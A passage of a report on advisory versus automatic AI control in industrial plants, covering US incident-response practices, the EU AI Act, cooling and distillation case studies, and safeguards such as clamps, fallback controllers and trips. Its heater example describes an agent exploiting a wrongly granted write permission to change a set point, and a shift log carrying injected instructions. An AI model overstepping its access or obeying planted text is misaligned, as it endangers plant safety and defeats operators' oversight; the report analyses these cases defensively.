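On 16 October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which gives ten practices for handling incidents in which AI agents act outside their authority. The title uses "super intelligence" because a recent executive order requires US agencies to use that term in place of "artificial intelligence", according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

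The practices are voluntary. They are mainly for organizations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, but may also apply to companies that deploy such agents. A plant can mostly ignore them if its AI is a small combustion model, but probably shouldn't if it gives a general-purpose agent access to its data and software tools.

NIST, NSA and CISA define a control incident as significant uninstructed action by an agent that compromises the limits set by its operator, the organization that runs it. Their examples include unauthorized manipulation of physical actuators. A near-miss is an event that falls short of a control incident but carries a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

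The heater shows what the definition covers:

- The agent finds that its read-only account can write after all and changes the oxygen set point to save fuel. This is a control incident, even if the new value is perfectly safe.
- The agent tries to write the set point and the historian refuses. The plant could reasonably record this as a near-miss.
- Hostile text in a shift log tells the agent to write the set point, and it does. The agencies treat this as an instructed action, because an attacker directed it, so it isn't primarily a control incident. It may well be an ordinary cybersecurity incident.
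- The agent recommends 2.1% while the casing leaks, and the operator enters it. The agent did exactly what the plant asked of it, so this isn't a control incident at all.

Withholding write access does not prevent the last case. NIST seems aware of this gap. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that the agency plans to revise its general guide to incident response and is considering a separate part on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions that may cause harm. Until then, a plant should define its own category for harmful advice and count the cases in which an operator caught it, since those will be far more common than accidents.

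The agencies' preventive practices are more directly useful. They say an agent should have only the access its task requires, its network connections should go through a monitored gateway, and staff should be able to stop it quickly. They also say instructions should state the limits of the task, but warn organizations to expect agents to frequently find and exploit incorrect settings.

This makes a read-only account riskier, because the AI itself may find a wrong permission that previously mattered mainly if an intruder found it. The case for an external limit such as a data diode is therefore stronger for a capable agent than for a regression model, even if both do the same job.

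The agencies would allow AI systems to test the safeguards by attacking them, but only where actions outside the test's scope couldn't harm critical systems. For the heater, that means using a test bench with a spare controller and no connection to the plant.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act is legally binding, and its heaviest duties apply to AI systems that it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) summarizes the two ways a system can qualify as high-risk.

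The first covers AI that is itself a regulated product, or a safety component of one, if an outside body must assess the product. The second covers uses listed in the Act's Annex III. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that these include safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

A refinery that makes petrol and diesel doesn't obviously belong on this list, so the heater's AI may fall outside the second route simply because of its industry. The same AI on a boiler that heats a town would be in a listed sector, and the outcome would then depend on whether it is a safety component.

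#### What counts as a safety component

SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* describes two alternative tests. An AI system qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or if it has some other purpose but its failure or malfunction would endanger them.

Neither test asks whether the software has write access. **An advisory system can fall outside the high-risk class, but calling it advisory isn't enough to put it there.**

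An AI adviser that gives early warning of dangerous conditions in the town's boiler probably meets the first test, even though it only displays messages. Another adviser recommends less air to the boiler to save fuel. Its purpose isn't safety, and whether it meets the second test depends on how one counts the safeguards.

Advisory AI could be included because bad advice can cause an explosion if the operator follows it. The argument against including it is that an operator reviews the advice and an independent trip cuts off the gas, so a malfunction of the AI doesn't endanger anyone by itself. Taking these safeguards into account might also exclude a fuel-saving program with write access, provided that the trip is good enough, while ignoring them would include almost any software that influences combustion.

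McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* describes a narrow gateway, because a system has to meet several conditions at once. SRD Rechtsanwälte stress that the second test also catches systems that at first seem to have nothing to do with safety. These readings differ in emphasis but can both be right, since the few systems that meet every condition may include some surprising ones. An operator of the town's boiler would be unwise to assume that a system fails the conditions just because it is described as "fuel optimization".

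The Act also exempts some uses on the Annex III list. These include AI that performs a narrow procedural task and AI that improves the result of a completed human activity, according to William Fry's *High-Risk AI in Financial Services*. Recommending an air setting for a burner is hard to describe as procedural.

Under the second exemption, the supplier could argue that the AI improved completed work if the operator first chose a set point and the AI then suggested a refinement. The argument is weaker if the AI proposes a set point of 2.1% before the operator has formed a view. The order in which the screen shows information might therefore affect the legal argument. But the argument is untested, so a supplier that rearranged its screen only to gain the exemption would be taking a considerable risk.

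#### Draft guidelines and later dates

The European Commission published its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* on 19 May 2026. The guidelines state that they aren't binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor, still expects market surveillance authorities to start from the Commission's reading. It reports that consultation closed on 23 July and that the Commission intends to adopt the final version by the end of 2026.

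Companies also have more time than they expected, because the rules for Annex III systems will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Arthur Cox. The rules for high-risk AI built into products, including industrial machinery, will apply from 2 August 2028, according to Fedi, in *EU Commission launches consultation on draft guidelines for high-risk AI systems*.

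A plant that buys an AI system for the town's boiler in late 2026 will probably still be using it when the rules apply, so it would make sense to write the supplier's classification, and the reasons for it, into the contract now.

### Where the schemes disagree

The table applies the three schemes to versions of the combustion AI on the town's boiler. The entries are interpretations, and the EU entries assume that no exemption applies.

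| Version of the AI | December 2025 guidance | US incident practices | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displays an oxygen set point | Passive: advice goes through the plant's change process | Bad advice alone isn't a control incident | High-risk if its failure would endanger people or property |
| Writes the set point after approval | Has a human in the loop, but also an inbound connection | A significant write without approval is an incident | Same test as above |
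| Writes the set point within fixed limits | Active control, which the plant should limit | A significant write outside its authority is an incident | Same test as above |
| Language model that diagnoses dangerous alarms | Shouldn't make the safety decision | Bad advice alone isn't a control incident | Probably high-risk because of its purpose |

The December guidance puts most weight on what an AI can do to the plant, so it treats the first three versions differently. The EU tests depend on the AI's purpose and on the harm its failure could cause. The same tests apply to display and automatic control, although automatic control would make the failure test easier to meet because no operator would review each change. An early-warning system without write access could carry more legal duties than an automatic fuel optimizer if a regulator accepted that the trip makes the optimizer's failures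 harmless.

Under the incident practices, an event counts as an incident only if the agent exceeded its authority. A plant that used them as its only measure of safety would log a harmless but unauthorized change to the set point, but not authorized advice that led an operator to damage the boiler.

The refinery's heater falls into the largest gap in these rules. If the heater isn't part of a regulated product that brings it under the Act's first route, the EU's high-risk rules don't apply to its AI. The American guidance is voluntary, which leaves the ordinary law on plant safety. If an accident began with a leaking casing and a plausible recommendation from the AI, investigators would find the operator's name beside the set-point change in the control system's records. They would find the AI's part only if the plant had chosen to log its advice.

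## When and how advice can become automatic action

If an advisory AI has performed well, a plant's managers may want to let it change settings without an operator. Google took this step with cooling in its data centres, and its published accounts cover both the advisory and automatic periods.

### Google's data centres

Servers produce a lot of heat, which pumps, chillers and cooling towers remove. Evans and Gao (2016), in *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%*, describe how Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind trained neural networks on stored readings from thousands of sensors. One group of networks predicted power usage effectiveness, the energy the whole building uses divided by the energy its computers use. Two other groups predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, so the software could avoid recommending settings that would break an operating limit.

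Google tested the system on a live data centre by switching its recommendations on and off. The company reports a 40% cut in cooling energy and a 15% cut in overhead, which is all the energy the building uses beyond its computers. In a building with a power usage effectiveness of 1.12, a 15% cut in overhead would lower total electricity use by about 1.6%. The published chart covers one typical day, and Evans and Gao don't give the test's length or a margin of error.

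*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that Google's data centre operators learned some useful practices from the AI's advice, such as spreading the cooling load over more machines. But they told the developers that carrying out the advice took too much effort and supervision, and asked whether Google could get similar savings without the manual work. The automatic system that followed makes a decision every five minutes, or 288 a day. If an operator needed two minutes for each decision, the work would take 9.6 hours a day.

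In August 2018, Google announced that an AI was directly controlling cooling at several of its data centres. MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) described the algorithm as managing the cooling "all by itself", but operators still supervised it and could take over at any time. The AI runs in the cloud, reads the sensors, chooses the settings it predicts will use the least energy within the safety limits, and sends them to the data centre.

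Gamble and Gao list eight safeguards, which work at different moments:

- **Before a change**, the software discards actions in which it has low confidence. It checks the rest against limits that the operators have set, and the local control system then checks them against its own limits.
- **During operation**, the system watches for broken limits, and the cloud and the site stay in constant communication.
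- **When something goes wrong**, the system moves to a neutral state and hands over smoothly to the ordinary rules. A human override takes priority over anything the AI does.

The check by the local control system is especially valuable because it still works if the AI or the cloud server is faulty.

Energy savings per unit of cooling rose from 12% at the launch of automatic control to about 30% nine months later. Google had deliberately limited the AI to a narrow range of settings, giving up some savings for safety. Gamble and Gao attribute the improvement to additional training data. However, they compared the results with the sites' past performance, so weather or equipment changes might explain part of the improvement. The 30% also can't be compared directly with the earlier 40%, which came from an on-off test at one site.

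### Two commercial buildings

The most careful test of this approach came four years later, when Luo, Paduraru and colleagues tried a similar AI at a university and at a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic (*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, 2022). The AI used reinforcement learning, a method in which software learns which actions lead to good results. It sent new settings every five minutes, and the building's control system applied them automatically.

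For three months at each site, the AI alternated daily with a rule-based controller from Trane, a building-management company. The researchers discarded the first two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. Energy use under the AI was about 9% lower at the university and 13% lower at the complex.

This comparison is fairer than Google's because both controllers faced much the same weather. But the researchers worked for DeepMind, Google and Trane, and the tests ran between the warm and cool seasons. Savings were smaller in hot weather and at high load, when the equipment had little spare capacity. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the results as two field experiments rather than a broad, lasting rollout.

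The rule-based controller ran by default, and the AI could take over only after an operator turned on a switch. Control returned automatically to the rule-based controller if the AI broke a limit by more than the tolerated amount or found no permissible action. Either side could also withdraw the AI by hand, and Trane then had to turn the switch on again before the AI could resume. Other plants could sensibly make the AI just as easy to withdraw and require a person to turn it back on.

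The AI had to respect 59 limits on its actions and 24 on the resulting measurements. These limits were hard to write down because the building managers had never stated their requirements in this form. Some of the limits also conflicted, so no action could satisfy them all. Engineers automating the heater would likewise have to turn everything its operators know about a safe flame into rules.

One of the AI's successes also shows how a limit can fail when a sensor is wrong. The main supply water was not supposed to exceed 45 °F, and a chiller's thermometer read 2 °F higher than the one in the main pipe. The AI set the chiller to 47 °F, which brought the main reading to exactly 45 °F. This saves energy if the chiller's thermometer is wrong. If the main thermometer were wrong instead, the same adjustment would break the real limit while appearing to meet it. In a building, that would make some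 people slightly too warm, but in the heater with the leaking casing, an adjustment to satisfy a false oxygen reading could leave the flame short of air.

### A distillation column and later projects

The Japanese automation company Yokogawa (2022) describes a test with the chemical company JSR in which an AI ran part of a distillation column for 35 days. Ordinary controllers couldn't manage this part because the column used waste heat and was easily upset by rain or snow, so operators had been setting the valves by hand.

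The AI learned on a simulator built from the plant's design data. Engineers then checked its behaviour on past records and live data, and asked experienced operators whether they were satisfied with its instructions. They kept the plant's existing interlocks, which block unsafe operations, and planned what to do if the AI malfunctioned. The project took 18 months. Yokogawa doesn't report how often the operators disagreed with the AI, a figure that would have been useful to other plants.

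If the AI is withdrawn, the old controllers take over in the two buildings, but operators at the column have to resume a difficult manual task, which is harder if they have lost practice. Automating manual work therefore relieves operators the most but leaves them with the weakest fallback.

The test resumed after a maintenance shutdown and continued for nearly a year, and the plant then formally adopted the AI. Yokogawa (2023) reports that the plant used 40% less steam than under manual control, and says the same model still worked after the plant was modified. The steam figure is the companies' own and comes from a comparison with earlier operation.

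Yokogawa (2025) announced in October that several AI agents were controlling a unit at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia that removes acid gases using a liquid called amine. After simulator tests, engineers introduced the agents one section at a time and left the safety interlocks intact, according to Engineer Live's *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco’s Fadhili gas plant*. Preliminary results show 10–15% lower amine and steam use and about 5% lower power use.

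Advice alone can also save steam. Chemical Processing's *Evonik Applies AI Models to Live C4 Plant Operations* reports that daily steam use fell by an average of 6% after Evonik, a German chemical company, gave its operators an advisory dashboard in late 2024. Like the results from Japan, this is a before-and-after comparison, so other changes may have contributed. Evonik is now developing a way to transfer the dashboard's results automatically to its control systems.

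### Why a good advisory record is not enough

Suppose an AI has advised on the heater for a year without a single dangerous recommendation. If such recommendations occur independently at an average rate of λ per hour, the probability of seeing none in *n* hours is e^(−λ*n*). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which so clean a record would occur only 5% of the time:

e^(−λ*n*) = 0.05, so λ ≈ 3 / *n*

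A year of 8,760 hours gives a bound of 3.4 in 10,000 per hour, or three dangerous recommendations a year. Taken alone, the 840 hours of the JSR test rule out only rates above one dangerous action every 280 hours, or about every 12 days. The simulator tests and the interlocks are better reasons to think the column was safe.

The heater's hypothetical AI makes one hazardous recommendation a year on average, but it would still make none in 37% of years. A plant could easily decide to let it act automatically because of one lucky year.

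To show a dangerous failure rate below 1 in 100,000 per hour, the AI would need to run for 300,000 hours, or about 34 years, without a dangerous failure. That rate is the lowest that the UK fuel-storage guidance lets analysts assume for an ordinary control system, so it isn't a threshold for approving AI. A plant that met it would still need other protection layers, because the rate allows about one dangerous failure every 11 years, which is far too many for a heater that can explode.

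Running the same AI on 34 heaters would produce 34 heater-years of operating experience in one year, but only if the heaters are similar, the errors are independent and the software stays the same. Retraining the model restarts the count. If the model can't recognize casing leaks, all 34 heaters have the same weakness, and the record won't show it until one of them leaks.

These bounds are too favourable, because the record includes only the dangerous recommendations that somebody noticed. If reviewers notice only half of them, the upper bound doubles to 6/*n*. A recommendation based on a false but normal-looking oxygen reading is among those they are least likely to notice.

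The operators have also been filtering the advice. In the heater example they accepted only 30% of wrong recommendations, so a plant that judges the AI by what happened to the heater will underestimate the danger of automatic action by a factor of more than three. It should count every dangerous recommendation, including those the operators rejected.

Automatic action also changes the conditions the model operates under. While operators follow 40% of the advice, the heater still spends much of its time near 3.0% oxygen. Under automatic control, it would stay near the AI's recommended setting, where the model has less data and the flame has less spare air. The AI would also act in situations where operators used to refuse its advice, such as when the flame was unsteady.

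Luo and colleagues found that a model can predict well and still be unfit for control. Trane's old controller had used the same settings so consistently that its records showed little about the effect of changing them. A model trained on these records could accurately predict energy use from the weather and the cooling load while ignoring the settings, so it had no basis for choosing them.

To detect this, the researchers changed one setting at a time in the model's input and compared the predicted effect with what engineers expected. For example, at a low cooling load, two chillers should use more energy than one. Engineers could use the heater's model to predict how fuel use changes when oxygen falls from 3.0% to 2.1%. A predicted change far from 0.5% would be a reason not to give the AI access to the controls, however accurate its forecasts had been.

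Luo and colleagues eventually trained the model only on data from periods when the AI was in control, although they had about ten times as much from the old controller. About 5% of the time, the AI tried promising actions whose results were uncertain. This is reasonable when a mistake makes a room slightly warm, but an AI shouldn't test low oxygen levels in a heater the same way.

### How engineering reduces the burden of proof

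If other equipment can make an AI's dangerous choices harmless, a plant doesn't have to prove that the AI almost never makes them. That equipment can be much simpler than the AI and therefore much easier to test.

#### Clamps and rate limits

A clamp is a fixed range, and the controller rejects any set point outside it. The clamp must be configured in the heater's own oxygen controller, and the AI's account must not have permission to change it.

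Suppose engineers want the flame to survive an 8% jump in gas flow even when air equal to 5% of the flame's needs is leaking in through the casing. The chimney reading must then show at least 13% excess air, or about 2.7% oxygen. If a clamp sets 2.7% as the minimum, the AI can never request 2.1%, whatever its model predicts. The clamp also protects against an intruder who has the AI's password.

Lowering the oxygen from 3.0% to 2.7% saves less than 0.2% of the fuel, only about a third of the original saving. The clamp also fails if the leak is larger than the engineers assumed.

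A rate limit restricts how quickly the set point can move. If the AI may lower it by at most 0.1 percentage points every ten minutes, going from 3.0% to 2.7% takes about half an hour. That gives a carbon monoxide sensor and the operators time to react. But a rate limit only delays a persistent error, so the heater also needs the clamp.

#### A simple fallback controller

The Simplex design pairs an advanced controller, which nobody can fully verify, with a simple one that engineers have verified. A trusted decision module lets the advanced controller run only while it can keep the system safe or hand over to the simple one. Misra and colleagues describe a later version, Black-Box Simplex, for controllers whose inner workings are unavailable, which makes the idea relevant to neural networks.

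For the heater, the fallback could be the ordinary oxygen controller with a fixed set point of 3.0%. The decision module would be a short program that compares readings from the air and gas flow meters. Unlike the chimney sensor's readings, these aren't affected by air that leaks in above the flame.

The module has to switch early enough for the fallback to work. If the gas flow can jump by 8% before the damper responds, the module must switch while the flame still has at least 8% excess air. If the two flow meters together can be wrong by 4%, the threshold has to rise to about 12%, which corresponds to 2.5% oxygen if there is no leak. The meters' accuracy would then limit the fuel saving more than the AI's quality.

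The module should also switch when the AI's messages stop arriving or its data are out of date. Otherwise, the last set point would remain in place.

#### An untouched trip

The heater's trip is already separate from the AI and has to stay separate under automatic control, so the AI must have no way to bypass or reset it. The decision module shouldn't use the trip's sensor either, because one failed sensor could then disable both the module and the trip.

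With these layers in place, the clean year becomes more useful. Its upper bound was three dangerous actions a year. To keep accidents below one in 10,000 years, the safeguards together may fail no more than once in 30,000 demands. A decision module that fails once in 10 demands, an alarm response that fails once in 10 and a trip that fails once in 300 would just achieve this:

3 × (1/10) × (1/10) × (1/300) = 1 in 10,000 per year

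This assumes that the three are independent and use separate equipment. Engineers can test each within months or years. Establishing the same accident rate from the AI's record alone would take 30,000 accident-free years.

#### Tested reversal

Timo Lindfors of Advania wants an AI to present a plan for undoing each change before it makes the change. He also thinks the reversal should be automatic where possible, ETN reports. He is talking about network settings, but a plant can apply the same rule to its process.

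For the heater, reversal normally means returning to 3.0% oxygen. Engineers should practise it at low load, at high load and during a change of oil, and time how long the flame takes to settle. A reversal that works in steady running may be too slow when the gas flow is rising.

Restoring the old setting isn't always safe. If unburned gas has already collected in the firebox, a rush of fresh air could help it explode, so the procedure has to cut the gas first. An action that can't be undone, such as discarding a batch of product, is a poor candidate for automation even if the AI is usually right.

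### A staged path

A plan from the particle-physics laboratory CERN shows how a site can increase an AI's authority in steps. In *Proposal of an AI-Based Support Assistant for the ALICE-FIT Detector Setup*, Mermer, Muszyński and colleagues (2025) propose a language-model assistant for operators of the Fast Interaction Trigger, a detector. The ALICE experiment can't collect physics data without it, so the operators have to resolve faults quickly.

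After laboratory tests, the assistant would start with read-only access to measurements, alarm histories and approved documents, on a network with no internet connection. It would suggest diagnoses and show the source of each. Experts would mark how long each document is valid and retire outdated procedures.

The second step adds "Quick Commands", buttons for procedures that experts have approved in advance, such as resetting certain electronic boards under known safe conditions. Each command has fixed bounds and its own program, which developers can test separately. The assistant can propose a command but never start one. Before it runs, three things have to happen:

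1. The system confirms that the operator's role permits the command.
2. The operator reads the justification and a preview of the exact low-level operations, then confirms.
3. A separate service checks the state of the equipment and blocks the command if, for example, the particle beam is in an unexpected condition.

This is a good approve-to-execute design because the last check doesn't depend on the language model or on the operator's attention. The read-only stage is weaker than its name suggests, because the assistant would exchange data in both directions with the operators' control software, and permissions would have to prevent it from writing. A data diode would rule out this two-way exchange.

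Mermer and colleagues plan to track the accuracy of suggestions, time to diagnosis, manual interventions per shift, response times, workload and trust. They don't say what values would justify moving to Quick Commands or withdrawing them, and the proposal has no results yet. Some of the measures could mislead. Operators would rate each suggestion as correct, partially correct or incorrect, but an operator convinced by a wrong diagnosis will rate it as correct. Fewer manual interventions could mean the assistant is helping or that operators have stopped intervening when they should.

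The table sketches a path for the heater with explicit criteria. The numbers are hypothetical, and a plant would have to set its own.

| Stage | Before the AI enters it | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow operation | The AI passes replay tests, including frozen sensors | The team finds any route by which the AI can write |
| Advice on a screen | Three months of live data, with a start-up, and at most 10 wrong recommendations in 200 | More than 10 of the last 200 recommendations are wrong |
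| Pre-approved commands | Crews reject at least 8 in 10 wrong recommendations in drills, and the clamp passes every test | Crews fall below 8 in 10, or a command runs outside its limits |
| Bounded automation | The fallback works in every operating condition, and tests support a trip failure rate of 1 in 300 | The trip activates, carbon monoxide rises, or the fallback fails a test |

Much of the evidence for the last stage concerns the safeguards. Lindfors suggests loosening an AI's limits as things work, which is sensible for faults that show up quickly. Rare faults may not occur while things are working, so the plant also needs a reason to believe that its safeguards would handle them under the looser limits.

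Wherever an instrument can detect a problem, the switch from automatic action back to advice needs to be automatic. An engineer should find the cause before automatic action resumes, since an AI that resumes by itself may keep repeating the same error. A plant can also stop at any stage on the way to automatic action, and many will have no good reason to reach the last one.

### The pressure to automate

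In his essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), Gwern Branwen argues that AI systems that only advise face pressure to become agents, meaning systems that act. Agents are faster and cheaper because they don't wait for people. They can also become more capable by choosing informative actions and learning from the results.

Both parts of the argument fit the cooling projects. Google's operators found the manual work too burdensome and asked for an alternative. Luo and colleagues got better training data from the AI's own actions than years of routine control would probably have provided, because routine control rarely tries anything new. Evonik is developing automatic transfer even though its advisory dashboard already appears to save steam. The CERN plan included commands before anyone had tested the advice.

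However, pressure to automate doesn't always lead to automation. Operators use the Dutch GridOptions tool to choose among strategies for the next day, and automating that choice would save little labour. The pressure is strongest where the AI makes many small decisions, so plant managers who want to keep it advisory should ask for fewer, more valuable recommendations.

Speed is the clearest reason to automate. In the simulated acetone plant, a failed pump could stop production in about seven minutes. Vyas and Mercangöz estimate that the simulated faults cost $399,000 when no agent intervened. Three of the four language models recovered between $209,000 and $265,000 of that when checks screened their actions. An advisory system would have recovered less whenever the operator responded too slowly.

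**Workload** can also be a reason to automate. At the four hypothetical heaters, the time operators spent on advice offset more than half of the fuel saving. At JSR, automation relieved operators of setting valves around the clock, a tiring task in which people make mistakes.

Human approval can become a formality. Suppose operators approve 95% of hazardous commands because they have learned that the AI is usually right. Under LOPA's strict rule, their alarm response then gets no credit and only the trip remains, so one hazardous recommendation a year leads to 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.095 accidents a year. With no approval step and both layers intact, the rate was 0.01. Approval is worth keeping only if operators reject enough hazardous commands, which a plant can measure in drills.

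The reasons to keep the AI advisory concern events that rarely occur in trials. An AI may control the heater well for years and then encounter a combination of faults that neither its developers nor the engineers who set the clamp had considered. An operator might at least notice something odd about the flame. Operators become less likely to notice as they lose practice, and they lose it faster when they only watch.

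Automating also adds security risks. A plant that automates has to give up its data diode or move the AI inside the plant network. Moving it inside avoids a permanent inbound connection, but staff still have to bring in updates, and a compromised update would have write access. Clamps limit what an intruder can do with the AI's account, but they don't stop the intruder from using the AI's server to reach other equipment.

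### Which tasks suit which arrangement

Automatic action is most attractive when the best setting changes often, mistakes do little harm and can be reversed, and a conventional controller can take over. Cooling an office building meets all three conditions. A data centre meets most of them, although overheated servers are a more serious problem than warm rooms. The distillation column benefits greatly from frequent adjustment but has a weaker fallback.

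Pre-approved commands suit discrete actions with clear preconditions, such as resetting an electronic board or starting a spare pump. The operator has one definite thing to verify, and a separate program can check the same conditions.

Advice suits decisions that are infrequent or depend on information no instrument records, such as when to repair a machine, how to start up after a shutdown, or how to investigate an unusual smell or vibration. Honeywell's assistant at the Port Arthur refinery is one example, since its warnings give operators time to investigate a fast-changing unit. BIC Magazine's *TotalEnergies pilots control room AI* says the assistant is meant to support operators' judgement rather than replace it. Engineers should review changes to clamps, alarm limits and trips, even when an AI suggests them.

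The heater is a weak case for automation. If its gas costs $2.5 million a year, the saving within the clamp is only about $4,000, which probably wouldn't pay for building and testing the safeguards. An operator could get nearly all of that saving by entering 2.7% once, after the necessary checks. Automatic control would be worthwhile only if the best oxygen level changed from hour to hour, for example because the refinery kept changing the mixture of gases it burned. The refinery would then also have to recalculate the 2.7% clamp, which assumes natural gas.
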